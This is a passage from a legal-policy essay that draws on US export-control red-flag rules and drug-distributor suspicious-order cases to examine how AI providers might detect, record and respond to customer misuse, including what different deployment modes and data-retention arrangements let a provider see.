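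BIS can also require a company to treat a product as restricted until the company shows otherwise. A factory that makes certain advanced chips for an outside designer must presume that they are restricted data-center chips unless it can rebut this in one of the permitted ways, so it can't avoid the restrictions by not asking what a chip is for. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the November rule narrowed these options for designers that BIS hasn't approved or authorized.

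In May 2025 BIS went further and warned the whole industry that the production of Huawei's Ascend AI chips had probably involved a violation of US rules. Anyone who used those chips without authorization therefore risked breaching General Prohibition Ten. After that public warning, a buyer would struggle to claim that it had never considered the possibility.

### Seagate and Cadence

In August 2020 BIS extended its controls on Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, to many foreign-made products that depended on US technology. Seagate's only two competitors in the hard drive market stopped selling drives to Huawei, which was a warning sign for Seagate. Seagate decided that the new rule didn't cover its drives and kept selling them, becoming Huawei's only supplier of hard drives and signing a three-year cooperation agreement with it.

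By September 2021 Seagate had shipped more than 7.4 million drives, worth about $1.1 billion. In April 2023 BIS imposed a $300 million penalty, which it said was more than twice Seagate's profit on the sales. Seagate said it had believed the sales were legal. BIS didn't have to disprove this, because the violation didn't require knowledge.

When every other supplier stops selling to a large customer just after a rule changes, an exporter has good reason to ask the regulator before taking over their orders. The withdrawal of Seagate's competitors didn't prove that Seagate had misread the rule, since companies with cautious lawyers sometimes give up lawful business.

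In February 2015 the US government put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List because of its work on supercomputers thought to support nuclear weapons research. The Chinese subsidiary of Cadence Design Systems, a California company that makes chip-design software, kept supplying the university under another name, Central South CAD Center. Some employees knew who the customer was. That May, the head of sales in China told colleagues to use the center's name in English and to write the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive".

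Cadence pleaded guilty to conspiracy in July 2025 and agreed to pay about $140 million in combined criminal and civil penalties. The company was still liable even though, according to the Justice Department, employees in China had hidden the customer's identity from other staff, including some who worked on export compliance. The email about names is evidence of actual knowledge, as an order not to write things down would be. A compliance officer in California could also have resolved the red flag without reading Chinese, by asking for evidence of who ran the center and where it used the software.

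### Diverted AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has required licenses for sending the most powerful AI chips to China, and smugglers have routed them through other countries. In May 2025 BIS published guidance with red flags specific to this trade. One is a customer that first bought advanced chips after October 2022. Another is a data center that can't show it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips it has ordered.

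A supplier can check the second flag with arithmetic. A server with eight H100 chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so an order of 1,000 servers needs roughly 10 megawatts before cooling. If the customer's building has a 2-megawatt supply, it can run at most a fifth of the order. Either the customer has a contract for more power, which it can show the supplier, or most of the servers are going somewhere else.

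Several criminal cases involve flags that are almost as plain:

- In August 2025 prosecutors charged two people who ran ALX Solutions, a small California company, with exporting AI chips illegally. According to the complaint, one invoice for about $28 million named a customer in Singapore, but a US export officer couldn't find the company at its address. ALX allegedly received payments from companies in China and Hong Kong instead of from the customers named in its export papers.
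- In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Janford Realtor, a Florida company that they said had never taken part in a real estate transaction. It is very close to the bakery ordering lasers.
- Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Prosecutors said the wider network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company.

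Insiders can defeat a supplier's checks. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two others over the sale of about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia. Many of the servers allegedly went on to China. According to the indictment, the conspirators put out thousands of dummy servers for inspectors to count. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which said the alleged conduct broke its policies. Inspectors who match serial numbers or ask to see the machines running are harder to fool than those who only count machines.

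The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) announced in November that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current administration. The prominent cases are mostly against alleged smugglers, so they are little help in judging how many red flags a chip maker may ignore before it is liable.

### What did Nvidia know about Megaspeed?

The dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, may provide an answer. Megaspeed has reportedly bought $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware since 2023, including more than 136,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026). The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 over possible export violations and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. The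 Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, which has said it complies with US export rules.

Nvidia says its decision to cut off Megaspeed was voluntary, because Megaspeed was not on the Entity List and Nvidia had received no "is informed" letter about it. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told House investigators in a prepared statement on December 1 that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them. Gioino reports that, according to the Democratic congressman Gregory Meeks, Huang had accepted under oath by the end of the day that some Nvidia chips had reached China. The committee's Republicans said Huang didn't know or couldn't recall what checks Nvidia had done on Megaspeed.

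Two days later he told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This shows only general knowledge of smuggling, but it makes a red flag about a particular customer harder to dismiss.

A letter would have removed any doubt about what Nvidia knew, but under the guidance a company must inquire once there is a red flag, whoever notices it, so the lack of a letter is only a limited defense. Megaspeed first bought from Nvidia after October 2022, but that timing became a published warning sign only in May 2025, when nearly all of the sales had already happened. The important evidence will be what Nvidia's sales and compliance staff saw before then, and what they asked.

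Attorney General Todd Blanche said on December 6 that Nvidia is not a target of the investigation. He said prosecutors have no evidence of a crime by anyone there but would bring charges if they found some. Ma (2026) also reports in *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated' but AG Blanche leaves open* that Nvidia has delayed its quarterly results because of its own inquiry, which is still under way.

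### Who owns the customer?

Since 2023 the controls on advanced chips have covered companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China even when they operate elsewhere, so a Chinese company can't avoid them just by opening a subsidiary in Malaysia. A supplier that records only the delivery address will therefore miss some of the customers the controls cover. BIS issued further guidance on headquarters and parent companies in May 2026.

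BIS tried to extend a similar idea to the Entity List in September 2025. Its affiliates rule applied the restrictions on a listed company to any foreign company in which listed companies together own 50% or more. If one listed company owns 30% of a customer and another owns 25%, the customer is restricted. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025) describes the rule as imposing strict liability and an "affirmative responsibility" to find out who owns a customer.

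The rule came with Red Flag 29. An exporter that knows a customer has a listed owner must work out the owner's percentage, and if it can't, it must get any license that the owner's listing would require. A customer whose ownership can't be determined is therefore treated as restricted, which reverses the usual effect of ignorance.

Neither the rule nor Red Flag 29 is in force. BIS suspended both for a year in November 2025, during a truce in the trade dispute with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension through January 10, 2027.

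In the meantime, restrictions generally apply only to companies on the list. But Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule One Year Effective November 10* notes that an exporter dealing with a listed company's subsidiary should still check for signs that the goods will end up with the parent. When BIS issued the rule, it also said that a listed company's significant minority stake in another company is a red flag, according to Freshfields, another law firm.

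### The exporters' complaints

Exporters complain that the flags are too vague. The list is not exhaustive, and many honest customers match several descriptions. For example, a large share of the AI industry first bought advanced chips after October 2022 because the companies were founded later.

Even specialists can find the rules hard to follow. When BIS suspended the affiliates rule, lawyers at ArentFox Schiff asked publicly whether the notice contained typos, because it appeared to leave Red Flag 29 in force. A later note in the regulations confirmed the suspension.

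Ownership checks are also expensive, particularly where company registers are closed to the public. The first question on ArentFox Schiff's list of clients' questions came from a company that had bought costly screening software to comply with a rule that BIS then suspended. The company asked whether it could get its money back.

The most serious complaint is about hindsight. Once investigators know that a customer smuggled servers, its vague delivery date and unfamiliar freight company look damning, even though the same details may have appeared in hundreds of honest orders that nobody will ever examine.

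BIS's guidance partly answers each complaint. Without a red flag, an exporter can generally take the customer's word. If there is a red flag, the exporter may still go ahead with the sale once it has a good explanation for it. If the exporter can't decide, it can call BIS or apply for a license, which shifts the decision to the government.

This is a good answer for a company selling a few large machines, where a week of questions costs little compared with the price. It is weaker for a company with thousands of small orders, or one whose customer will buy elsewhere while a license application is pending. BIS's abandoned 2004 proposal would have partly met the objection about hindsight by giving a safe harbor to exporters that followed set steps. Without a safe harbor, an exporter's best protection is a record, made before the sale, of what it saw and why it was satisfied.

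### A record an AI provider could copy

An AI provider could use the same kind of record for a suspicious account. Suppose a customer registered as a bookkeeping company has been drafting ransom notes, and says when asked that it trains hospital staff to recognize extortion. The completed record might look like this:

| Entry | Why it is there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What staff saw, and when | It fixes what the company knew on a given date | March 3: reviewer reads two ransom notes naming real hospitals |
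| Why it is odd | A later reader can judge the concern without hindsight | Bookkeepers don't normally write ransom notes |
| Who is responsible | The flag can't get lost between teams | Head of investigations, who has no sales target |
| What the customer said | It gives an honest customer a chance to explain | March 4: says the notes are for training courses at both hospitals |
| What independent evidence showed | The customer has a stake in the answer | March 5: company is three weeks old; no sign of any courses; customer won't let the provider call either hospital |
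| What remains unexplained | It stops a partial answer from closing the case | No evidence of a contract with either hospital |
| Decision, reason and approval | It shows that someone with authority weighed the facts | March 5: explanation rejected; account suspended; sales informed |
| What would reopen the decision | New facts may point either way | A signed contract that a hospital confirms |

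A genuine training company could probably clear this up in an afternoon by producing a contract and agreeing to a phone call. The provider would then have a record of why it let the account continue, which would help if the filter flagged the account again or if somebody later accused the provider of ignoring the notes.

The provider's record should also state what the customer could do between the first flag and the decision. An exporter can usually leave this out because it can keep a server in the warehouse while it asks questions, whereas an AI customer is already using the product. In this example, the provider might have blocked the customer from drafting more ransom notes on March 3 and left the rest of the account running for two days.

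## Stopping suspicious orders: the rules for drug suppliers

A drug wholesaler fills thousands of routine orders from the same pharmacies, so it can't question each one the way an exporter with a few large sales can. It has to notice when a pharmacy starts buying too much. US prosecutors first used conspiracy law against careless suppliers, which meant they had to prove what the supplier intended. Regulators later required suppliers to report suspicious orders regardless of anyone's intent.

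### Sugar and morphine

In the late 1930s, bootleggers ran 22 illegal stills around Utica, New York, using sugar, yeast and cans from local traders. A jury convicted five traders of joining the distillers' conspiracy. One of them, a grocer called Alberico, had refused to give a distiller credit, telling him, "I could not trust you, because your business is too risky."

An appeals court threw out all five convictions, and the Supreme Court agreed in *United States v. Falcone* (1940). Justice Harlan Stone accepted that jurors could find some of the traders knew what their customers were making. But the evidence didn't show that they knew the distillers were working together, and nobody can join a conspiracy without knowing it exists. The government had conceded that knowingly supplying a lone distiller does not by itself make a trader his co-conspirator.

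Direct Sales, a mail-order drug wholesaler in Buffalo, relied on *Falcone* three years later and lost. Its customer John Tate was a doctor in Calhoun Falls, South Carolina, a town of about 2,000 people. The average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. Between November 1937 and January 1940, Tate bought 79,000 half-grain tablets, roughly 180 times as much morphine as an average doctor would have used in that time. He sold it to addicts and dealers.

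The Bureau of Narcotics had warned the company in 1936 that convicted doctors were using it as a source. The company's officers replied that they had sold only to registered buyers on official order forms, according to the trial court's opinion on the legal database vLex. The company did stop advertising lots of 5,000 tablets and sent Tate no more than 1,000 at a time. But in 1939, when he ordered 1,000 large tablets and 100 small ones on the same form, the company shipped the 1,000 and told him to reorder the rest separately. On a red sticker, it suggested that he think ahead and take advantage of the discounts. He ordered another 1,000 three days later.

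Justice Wiley Rutledge, writing for the Court, held that jurors could infer from all this that the company meant to help Tate break the law. The two cases differ in four ways:

| | The Utica traders | Direct Sales | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger of the product | Sugar, yeast and cans, which anyone could buy | Morphine, which doctors could buy only on official forms | A large order for a restricted drug is much harder to explain innocently |
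| Quantity | Vague evidence about how much each distiller bought | About 180 times an average doctor's needs | The supplier must have known that the use was illegal |
| Encouragement | None proved | Bulk lots, 50% discounts and the red sticker | The supplier wanted sales that it knew were illegal |
| Duration | Eight to ten sales, in Alberico's case | Years of regular orders | Long dealing can amount to an unspoken agreement |

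The supplier's encouragement of sales probably mattered most. In a footnote, Rutledge allowed that a supplier might escape a conspiracy charge even after a long series of sales to a buyer it knew to be a criminal, provided it did nothing to stimulate those sales.

A general-purpose AI model is more like sugar than morphine, because nearly everyone who buys it has an ordinary use for it. A version without safeguards, sold only to vetted security testers, would be closer to morphine, so a sudden jump in one tester's use would be stronger evidence of what the provider knew. An account manager who reads a customer's ransom notes and then offers that customer a volume discount is doing much what Direct Sales did with its sticker.

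### The duty to report

The modern rule for drug distributors, 21 CFR § 1301.74(b), requires them to "design and operate a system" that identifies suspicious orders of controlled drugs, and to report those orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Suspicious orders include those of unusual size or frequency and those that depart substantially from a normal pattern. Congress put the reporting duty into a statute in 2018, as Judge Barbara Keenan recounts in her opinion in *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation* (2025).

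A distributor can break this rule without knowing, or even suspecting, that a pharmacy is supplying addicts. Negligently failing to report a suspicious order is enough for a civil penalty. The DEA can also revoke the registration that lets a company sell controlled drugs, as it did to Masters Pharmaceutical, a nationwide pharmacy wholesaler.

The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld that decision in *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2017). Judge Cornelia Pillard's opinion explains that a distributor can report a suspicious order and refuse to ship it, in which case it doesn't have to investigate. Or it can investigate, but then it must do so properly, and it can ship the order only if what it learns dispels the suspicion.

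The main dispute was over how little evidence it takes to make an order suspicious. The administrative judge who first heard the case thought Masters had to report an order only if its staff concluded that the pharmacy was probably diverting drugs (passing them into illegal channels). The head of the DEA disagreed, citing a legal dictionary's phrase that suspicion can rest on "inconclusive or slight evidence". An order can also be suspicious for reasons other than its size, pattern or frequency. The DEA counted it against one pharmacy that customers paid cash for 85% of its controlled drugs, and against another that it paid Masters $39 for oxycodone that insurers reimbursed at $32.

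### How Masters cleared its own alarms

Masters had already paid $500,000 in 2009 to settle allegations that it had failed to report orders from rogue internet pharmacies, and it had promised to build a better monitoring system.

The new system looked strict. For each drug, a computer program set a pharmacy's limit at its highest monthly total in the previous six months. If the pharmacy's orders over 30 days went above the limit, the program held the latest one. It also held orders that came too often or at odd times. An employee then had to call the pharmacy for an explanation, record it and verify it independently. The employee also had to get a report of everything the pharmacy had recently dispensed and check the order against the pharmacy's whole file.

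Staff often skipped these steps. They deleted some held orders and cut others to fit the limit before shipping them. Cutting an order reduced the amount of oxycodone shipped, but it also hid that the pharmacy had asked for too much, which the DEA needed to know. Staff released other orders without any record of a phone call, and the DEA took the missing records as evidence that nobody had called.

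When employees did ask, they accepted almost any explanation. City View pharmacy said it needed the drugs for two small nursing homes, and there is no sign that Masters learned the homes' names. Some employees approved orders as within the customer's limit, although the program had held those orders for exceeding it. Others noted that they were filling an order "with reservation", which is worse than leaving no note because it shows that the employee still had doubts when the drugs went out.

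Masters argued that its program held a broad range of orders and that many of them were innocent. The court replied that, if so, only the staff's investigation could separate the good orders from the bad, and the staff had routinely failed to investigate. The AI provider in the earlier example, with 4,000 alerts a week and two reviewers, would have the same difficulty under a similar rule, because it could say that most of its alerts were false but not which ones.

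### Where to set the limit

The three largest US distributors, AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal Health and McKesson, used much looser limits than Masters did. Suppose a pharmacy has been buying about 4,000 tablets a month, with a peak of 4,500. Masters' program would hold the order that took it past 4,500. AmerisourceBergen multiplied the average of the last four months by three, so its limit would be about 12,000. Cardinal multiplied the average for pharmacies of similar size by four, so if those pharmacies bought 5,000 a month, its limit would be 20,000.

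Keenan notes that the DEA neither prescribed nor endorsed any formula. A limit based on a customer's own history rises with its orders, so a pharmacy that buys 20% more each month will triple its limit in six months if staff keep releasing the held orders. Comparing a pharmacy with others its size avoids this, but a multiplier of four could still let a lot of abuse through.

Suppliers also raised the limits. An AmerisourceBergen employee warned pharmacies that they were close to their limits, so they could request an increase and avoid having "a bunch of orders" reported to the DEA. McKesson employees called their company's increases "almost automatic". One AmerisourceBergen customer in Cabell County, West Virginia, exceeded its limit 775 times between 2007 and 2011, and the company reported 16 of those orders.

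The DEA considered every order held by Masters' program suspicious until staff cleared it, so a stricter program gave the agency more violations to find. A distributor with a limit three times as high would have had fewer held orders to explain, which gave distributors an incentive to monitor less strictly. But loose monitoring was also risky. In January 2017 McKesson agreed to pay $150 million over its failure to report suspicious orders. The Justice Department said the company had processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs in Colorado over five years and reported 16 of them.

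### Prosecuting suppliers

Prosecutors rarely bring criminal charges over suspicious orders, but in April 2019 they charged Rochester Drug Cooperative, a New York wholesaler, and its former chief executive, Laurence Doud. The company's staff identified about 8,300 "orders of interest" between 2012 and 2016 and reported four to the DEA. Compliance employees described one customer as "a DEA investigation in the making". Rochester's annual oxycodone sales grew from 4.7 million tablets to 42.2 million over the same years.

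The company admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $20 million in return for a deferred prosecution. Its former head of compliance pleaded guilty. In February 2022 a jury convicted Doud of conspiring to distribute drugs illegally and to defraud the United States, and the judge later sentenced him to 27 months in prison. Unlike the executives in most of the cases so far, Doud faced the kind of drug-trafficking charge that prosecutors bring against dealers.

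Four months after Doud's conviction, the Supreme Court made such charges harder to prove. *Ruan v. United States* (2022) involved two doctors prosecuted for writing prescriptions with no legitimate medical purpose. The statute makes it a crime to knowingly or intentionally distribute controlled drugs "except as authorized". Justice Stephen Breyer's majority opinion rejected the government's argument that a doctor should be convicted unless he had made an objectively reasonable effort to follow proper medical practice. Once a defendant produces evidence that he was authorized to prescribe, prosecutors must prove that he knew he was acting without authorization or intended to.

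A doctor who sincerely holds a foolish view of good medicine is therefore not guilty of this crime. But jurors don't have to believe him, and Breyer pointed out that the more unreasonable his claimed belief is, the more easily they can infer that he knew better. On remand, the appeals court overturned some of Ruan's convictions but upheld those for drug conspiracy, because jurors had to find that he knew the plan was unlawful to convict him of those. Courts have also continued to accept willful blindness of the kind in *Jewell* as proof of the required knowledge.

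*Ruan* concerned doctors, but wholesalers depend on the same authorization, so an executive in Doud's position could make a similar argument. That argument wouldn't help a company that is only defending its registration, because the DEA can revoke a registration without proving what anyone believed.

The FedEx prosecution shows why it matters whether a supplier has a reporting duty. Carriers don't have to register with the DEA, so FedEx had no duty to report suspicious orders, and prosecutors had to prove that it knowingly joined its customers' crimes. They relied partly on a policy that, according to the indictment, required FedEx's credit department to approve new online pharmacies because the government kept shutting down such businesses, which left their bills unpaid. Prosecutors also alleged that couriers had reported people stopping delivery trucks to demand packages of pills.

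The credit policy suggests that FedEx saw the legal risk clearly enough to protect its own money from it, but it proves only that the company knew the business as a whole was risky. When prosecutors dropped the case in June 2016, Judge Charles Breyer called FedEx "factually innocent" and said it had lacked criminal intent. UPS had been more cautious and settled for $40 million in 2013. It accepted that employees had been on notice of illegal online pharmacies among its customers and set up a program to screen them, and the government agreed not to prosecute.

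### Fifty billion dollars in settlements

The largest sums have come from civil suits. Thousands of state and local governments sued drug makers, distributors and pharmacies over the opioid epidemic, mostly claiming that the companies had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares. Newsday reports that the national settlements could be worth more than $50 billion, and that trials have not consistently favored either side.

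The three big distributors agreed to pay up to $21 billion, according to Carrier Management (2025). Johnson & Johnson, which made opioids, agreed to pay up to $5 billion, and the pharmacy chains CVS, Walgreens and Walmart agreed to pay about $13.8 billion in total. These deals are weak evidence of what the companies knew, because a company facing thousands of suits may settle just to end them.

Walgreens settled separately with the federal government in April 2025, agreeing to pay $350 million, plus another $50 million if the company was sold before its 2032 fiscal year. The government alleged that Walgreens had pressed pharmacists to fill prescriptions quickly, refused to give them its data on suspicious doctors and stopped them from warning each other. If the allegations are true, this comes close to what the export regulator calls self-blinding, because the people who had to judge each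 prescription couldn't see what head office knew. Walgreens disputed the government's legal theory and admitted no liability.

### Huntington's nine-year lawsuit

Huntington, West Virginia, and the surrounding Cabell County stayed out of the national deal with the distributors and went to trial. By 2017 more than one in ten of their residents were or had been addicted to opioids. The city and county wanted $2.5 billion from the three distributors for treatment, prevention and other programs over fifteen years.

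The plaintiffs in *Cabell County Commission v. AmerisourceBergen Drug Corporation et al* (2022) lost their case against the drug distributors in July 2022. Judge David Faber held that West Virginia's nuisance law didn't cover the sale of prescription drugs. He also held that the distributors had met their duties under the drug laws, which he read as requiring them only to avoid pharmacies that were essentially "adjuncts of the illicit market".

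The Fourth Circuit asked West Virginia's highest court whether nuisance law could apply, but that court declined to answer in May 2025 (WV MetroNews, 2025). In October 2025 the Fourth Circuit decided that nuisance law could apply and set aside the judgment. Judge Keenan held that the duty to look for suspicious orders applies to every order from every pharmacy. She wrote that much of the damage has been done by the time a pharmacy has become part of the illicit market. Her court told Judge Faber to consider how raising the limits had affected reporting. It also told him to consider whether the distributors should have noticed orders from pharmacies that served two doctors who had together prescribed more than 24 million pills. Both doctors eventually lost their licenses.

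Faber ruled for the distributors again in November 2026. He found that doctors acting in good faith had driven the volume of pills, and that the plaintiffs hadn't proved the distributors acted unreasonably, according to *Judge rules against Cabell-Huntington again in lawsuit against Big 3 opioid distributors* (Jenkins, 2026). "Distributors did not see individual prescriptions," Faber wrote. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Paul Farrell, said they would appeal.

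Before this result, Holland & Knight (2025) had summarized an analysis by the litigator Eric Alexander, who thought the Fourth Circuit had stretched state law and that the plaintiffs might still lose because of gaps in the evidence on causation. The DEA could revoke Masters' registration without proving that any particular pill reached an addict, but a city seeking $2.5 billion has to connect the unreported orders to the harm.

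Faber's reasoning is persuasive for the many pills that went to patients whose doctors honestly thought they needed them. It is less persuasive for the orders that exceeded a distributor's own limit. Distributors were supposed to check those orders because they couldn't see the prescriptions. Checking might have shown good-faith prescribing in most cases. In the others, a report to the DEA could have led to an investigation years earlier, though nobody can now say how many pills that would have stopped.

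### What AI providers can use

The most useful idea for an AI provider is to stop and check before supplying more. A wholesaler can hold one order of oxycodone while still delivering antibiotics to the same pharmacy. Similarly, an AI provider can hold a request for a higher usage limit, a very large batch of work or access to a model with fewer safeguards, because an honest customer can usually wait for those. Holding every doubtful prompt for two days wouldn't work, because customers expect answers in seconds.

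Limits should depend on the type of customer. Suppose accounting firms typically set off a provider's extortion filter less than once a month, while companies that train hospital staff to recognize extortion set it off forty times. Nine flags in a month would be unusual for an accounting firm but not for a training company. The provider should verify that a customer is a training company before giving it the higher limit.

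Sales staff shouldn't set these limits, for the same reason that they shouldn't set risk tiers. Whoever audits the provider could also use a simple test suggested by the distributors' files, and count how often the provider raised a customer's limit shortly before the customer would have reached it.

When a model refuses to write a ransom note but answers the customer's next question, the provider has prevented one harmful output, much as Masters' staff kept some pills from a pharmacy by trimming its orders. But if nobody counts the refusals, the provider never learns that the customer has asked for ransom notes thirty times.

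Other parts of the drug rules won't work for AI because they rely on safeguards it lacks. Every legal sale of oxycodone to a patient requires a prescription from a doctor who has, at least in theory, examined the patient. No independent professional approves a request for code or a persuasive letter. This makes the AI provider's job harder, and it means the provider can't use the distributors' excuse that thousands of doctors had judged the demand legitimate.

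Wholesalers also sell controlled drugs only to buyers registered with the DEA, so a pharmacy that loses its registration can't buy them from anyone. But if an AI provider closes a gang's account, the gang can open another the same day with a new email address and a different card.

Drug suppliers can also count pills. The Bureau of Narcotics told Direct Sales that an ordinary doctor needed at most 400 tablets a year, and the DEA now lets distributors see how much a pharmacy is buying from all its suppliers combined. An AI provider would learn much less from counting prompts, because prompts can't be meaningfully totaled the way bank deposits can.

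## What a model provider can see, and which signs should count as red flags

An AI provider can often read customers' own words about what they are trying to do, and these may reveal a crime more plainly than any order for oxycodone that a drug wholesaler receives. How much the provider can read, and for how long, depends on how it supplies the model.

### What each way of supplying a model reveals

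| How the customer gets the model | What the provider can normally see | What it normally can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | The account, the payments and whole conversations | What the user does with the answers |
| Developer interface | The business customer's account, plus prompts and answers for a limited time | Who is typing at the other end |
| Zero data retention contract | Each request while the model handles it, plus account and billing records | The content afterwards, and so most patterns across requests |
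| Resale through a cloud company | Whatever the resale contract passes on | Often the customer's name and payments |
| Downloadable weights | Downloads, and whatever other people report | Everything anyone does with the model |

The operator of a consumer app sees the most. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, very likely in Cambodia, that ran a fake dating agency aimed at young Indonesian men. Some of its workers told ChatGPT about their work, for instance by giving their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

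A developer interface lets a business build the model into its own software. By default, OpenAI stores prompts and answers sent through this interface, along with its filters' results, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or someone needs protection from harm.

Under a zero data retention contract, the provider keeps none of a request's content after handling it. OpenAI offers this to approved business customers, who become responsible for making sure their own users follow its rules. OpenAI's automated filters still check each request, so the company mainly gives up the ability to review requests later. The one exception is that OpenAI keeps any image its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires providers to report such material.

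When a cloud company resells a model, it usually contracts with the customer and bills them, but the model provider can still set conditions. Anthropic requires that prompts and answers for its most capable Claude models be kept for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies this rule on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as on its own service.

Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the publisher depends on other people to find out how the model is used. In one case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked for help editing status reports, which suggested to OpenAI that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT and that the wider effort used models running on the operators' own machines. The companies that had published those models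 had no comparable way of finding out.

This matters for liability because a publisher's help is usually complete on the day it releases the weights, before it could know about any particular gang. If a victim later sends proof that a gang is using the model, the publisher gains specific knowledge but can do little beyond revoking the gang's license, because it can't delete the gang's copy. Claims against publishers will therefore probably depend on what they had learned from testing before release. A publisher that also runs the model for customers, or helps one of them adapt it, is in a different position because it may be giving new help after a warning.

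### Good reasons not to look

Many customers have legitimate reasons for wanting a provider to keep nothing. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that the company consulted more than 100 business customers, many of which work under rules about who may see legally privileged papers or drug-safety reports. Stored conversations can also end up in court. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that when *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, the court ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have erased.

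Anthropic lost business because of the 30-day rule it introduced in June 2026 with its Claude Fable 5 model. According to the same comparison, many companies declined to use the model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on puzzles it keeps secret, wouldn't run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed the puzzles. In August, Anthropic acknowledged in a risk report that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if rivals didn't adopt something similar.

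It is hard to accuse a company of avoiding knowledge when it loses customers in order to keep logs. But a rival that offers zero retention to win those customers, such as hospitals, isn't necessarily trying to avoid learning about misuse.

OpenAI and Anthropic are now both trying to detect misuse without having their staff read the conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews Private Safety Processing, a system in which software looks for patterns across related requests. The content stays on the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's systems under encryption keys the customer controls. OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's version also lets customers hold the logs, and sends alerts to the customer's staff for review. Anthropic planned to phase it in from the fall of 2026, and in the meantime lets eligible customers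 use zero retention with its Fable models for internal work.

These systems suit a bank with a rogue employee or a stolen password, because the bank wants to know about the misuse. They work much less well when the customer is itself criminal. If a gang's front company qualified for Anthropic's version, the gang would receive the alert. If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse, it reserves the right to move a customer to a setting that lets its staff read flagged content, but it promises to notify the customer in writing first. So a provider has to check who its customers are before it offers them this kind of privacy.

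The new systems also make it harder for a provider to cite medical secrecy as its reason for not monitoring, because it will have to explain why it didn't use a method that leaves the logs with the hospital.

An investigator can often tell a privacy decision from an evasive one by its paperwork. An honest file would contain:

- the law, contract or customer request behind the decision, with a date earlier than any warning about that customer
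- the parts of the customer's work that the decision covers, and why a narrower limit wouldn't do
- a list of what the provider went on keeping, such as billing records, volumes and filter results
- the name of the person who approved it, who should have no sales target
- the events that would end the arrangement, such as a credible report from a victim.

The list of what the provider kept is probably the most revealing evidence. Medical confidentiality is a good reason not to store a doctor's notes, but it doesn't justify discarding the record that an extortion filter was triggered nine times.

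### How providers find misuse

The first check is usually a classifier, a program that scores each request or answer for signs of a particular kind of misuse. It can work fast enough to block an answer before the user sees it. But a classifier that judges one exchange at a time will miss a lot, because much criminal work looks ordinary in small pieces. In another of OpenAI's cases from February 2026, accounts posing as law firms that could recover money for fraud victims mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages. The clearest evidence of fraud was outside the conversations. There was no sign that the firms had a state bar license, and some gave street addresses that didn't seem to exist.

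Comparing accounts can reveal misuse that is not apparent from any single account. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The accounts generated more than 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 each, which a busy programmer could easily match. The scale becomes obvious only when the provider adds the accounts together, which requires keeping records long enough to compare them.

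A provider can also learn a lot from totals without opening anyone's conversation. It can count how often each kind of flag occurs by week, country or product feature, and use the counts to decide where to send its human reviewers. If a feature launched on Tuesday is producing ten times as many flags by Thursday, the counts will show the increase, though they won't identify a gang behind it.

Providers need human reviewers to confirm real misuse and clear false alarms. Anthropic lets only a small group of approved reviewers read retained conversations, typically after its automated systems flag them, and records every access in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Such a log protects customers from snooping, but it would also show a court who at the company had read a ransom note, and when.

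Some cases start with a tip, as when a lead from Meta prompted OpenAI to investigate an account that was probably in Russia. The user was writing articles that appeared on African news sites under the name of an academic who apparently doesn't exist. OpenAI could see the drafts, and Meta could see the Facebook pages that carried some of the user's other work. The user also seems to have made images with Gemini, Google's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already noted that offenders were increasingly combining several companies' models.

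It is usually hard to tell from these reports how long the misuse went on, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, stole a company's access key to an AI service and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations. The Cambodian dating scam was well established by the time OpenAI banned it, with separate departments, supervisors and daily reports on each victim. The scammers' messages suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time, though OpenAI couldn't verify this.

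The reports also cover only misuse that the companies caught and chose to describe. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and left out the others because it had too little detail about them. Its September 2026 report found no misuse of its Fable and Mythos models, apart from one case of copying. That is mildly encouraging, but Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three of the nine months the report covers.

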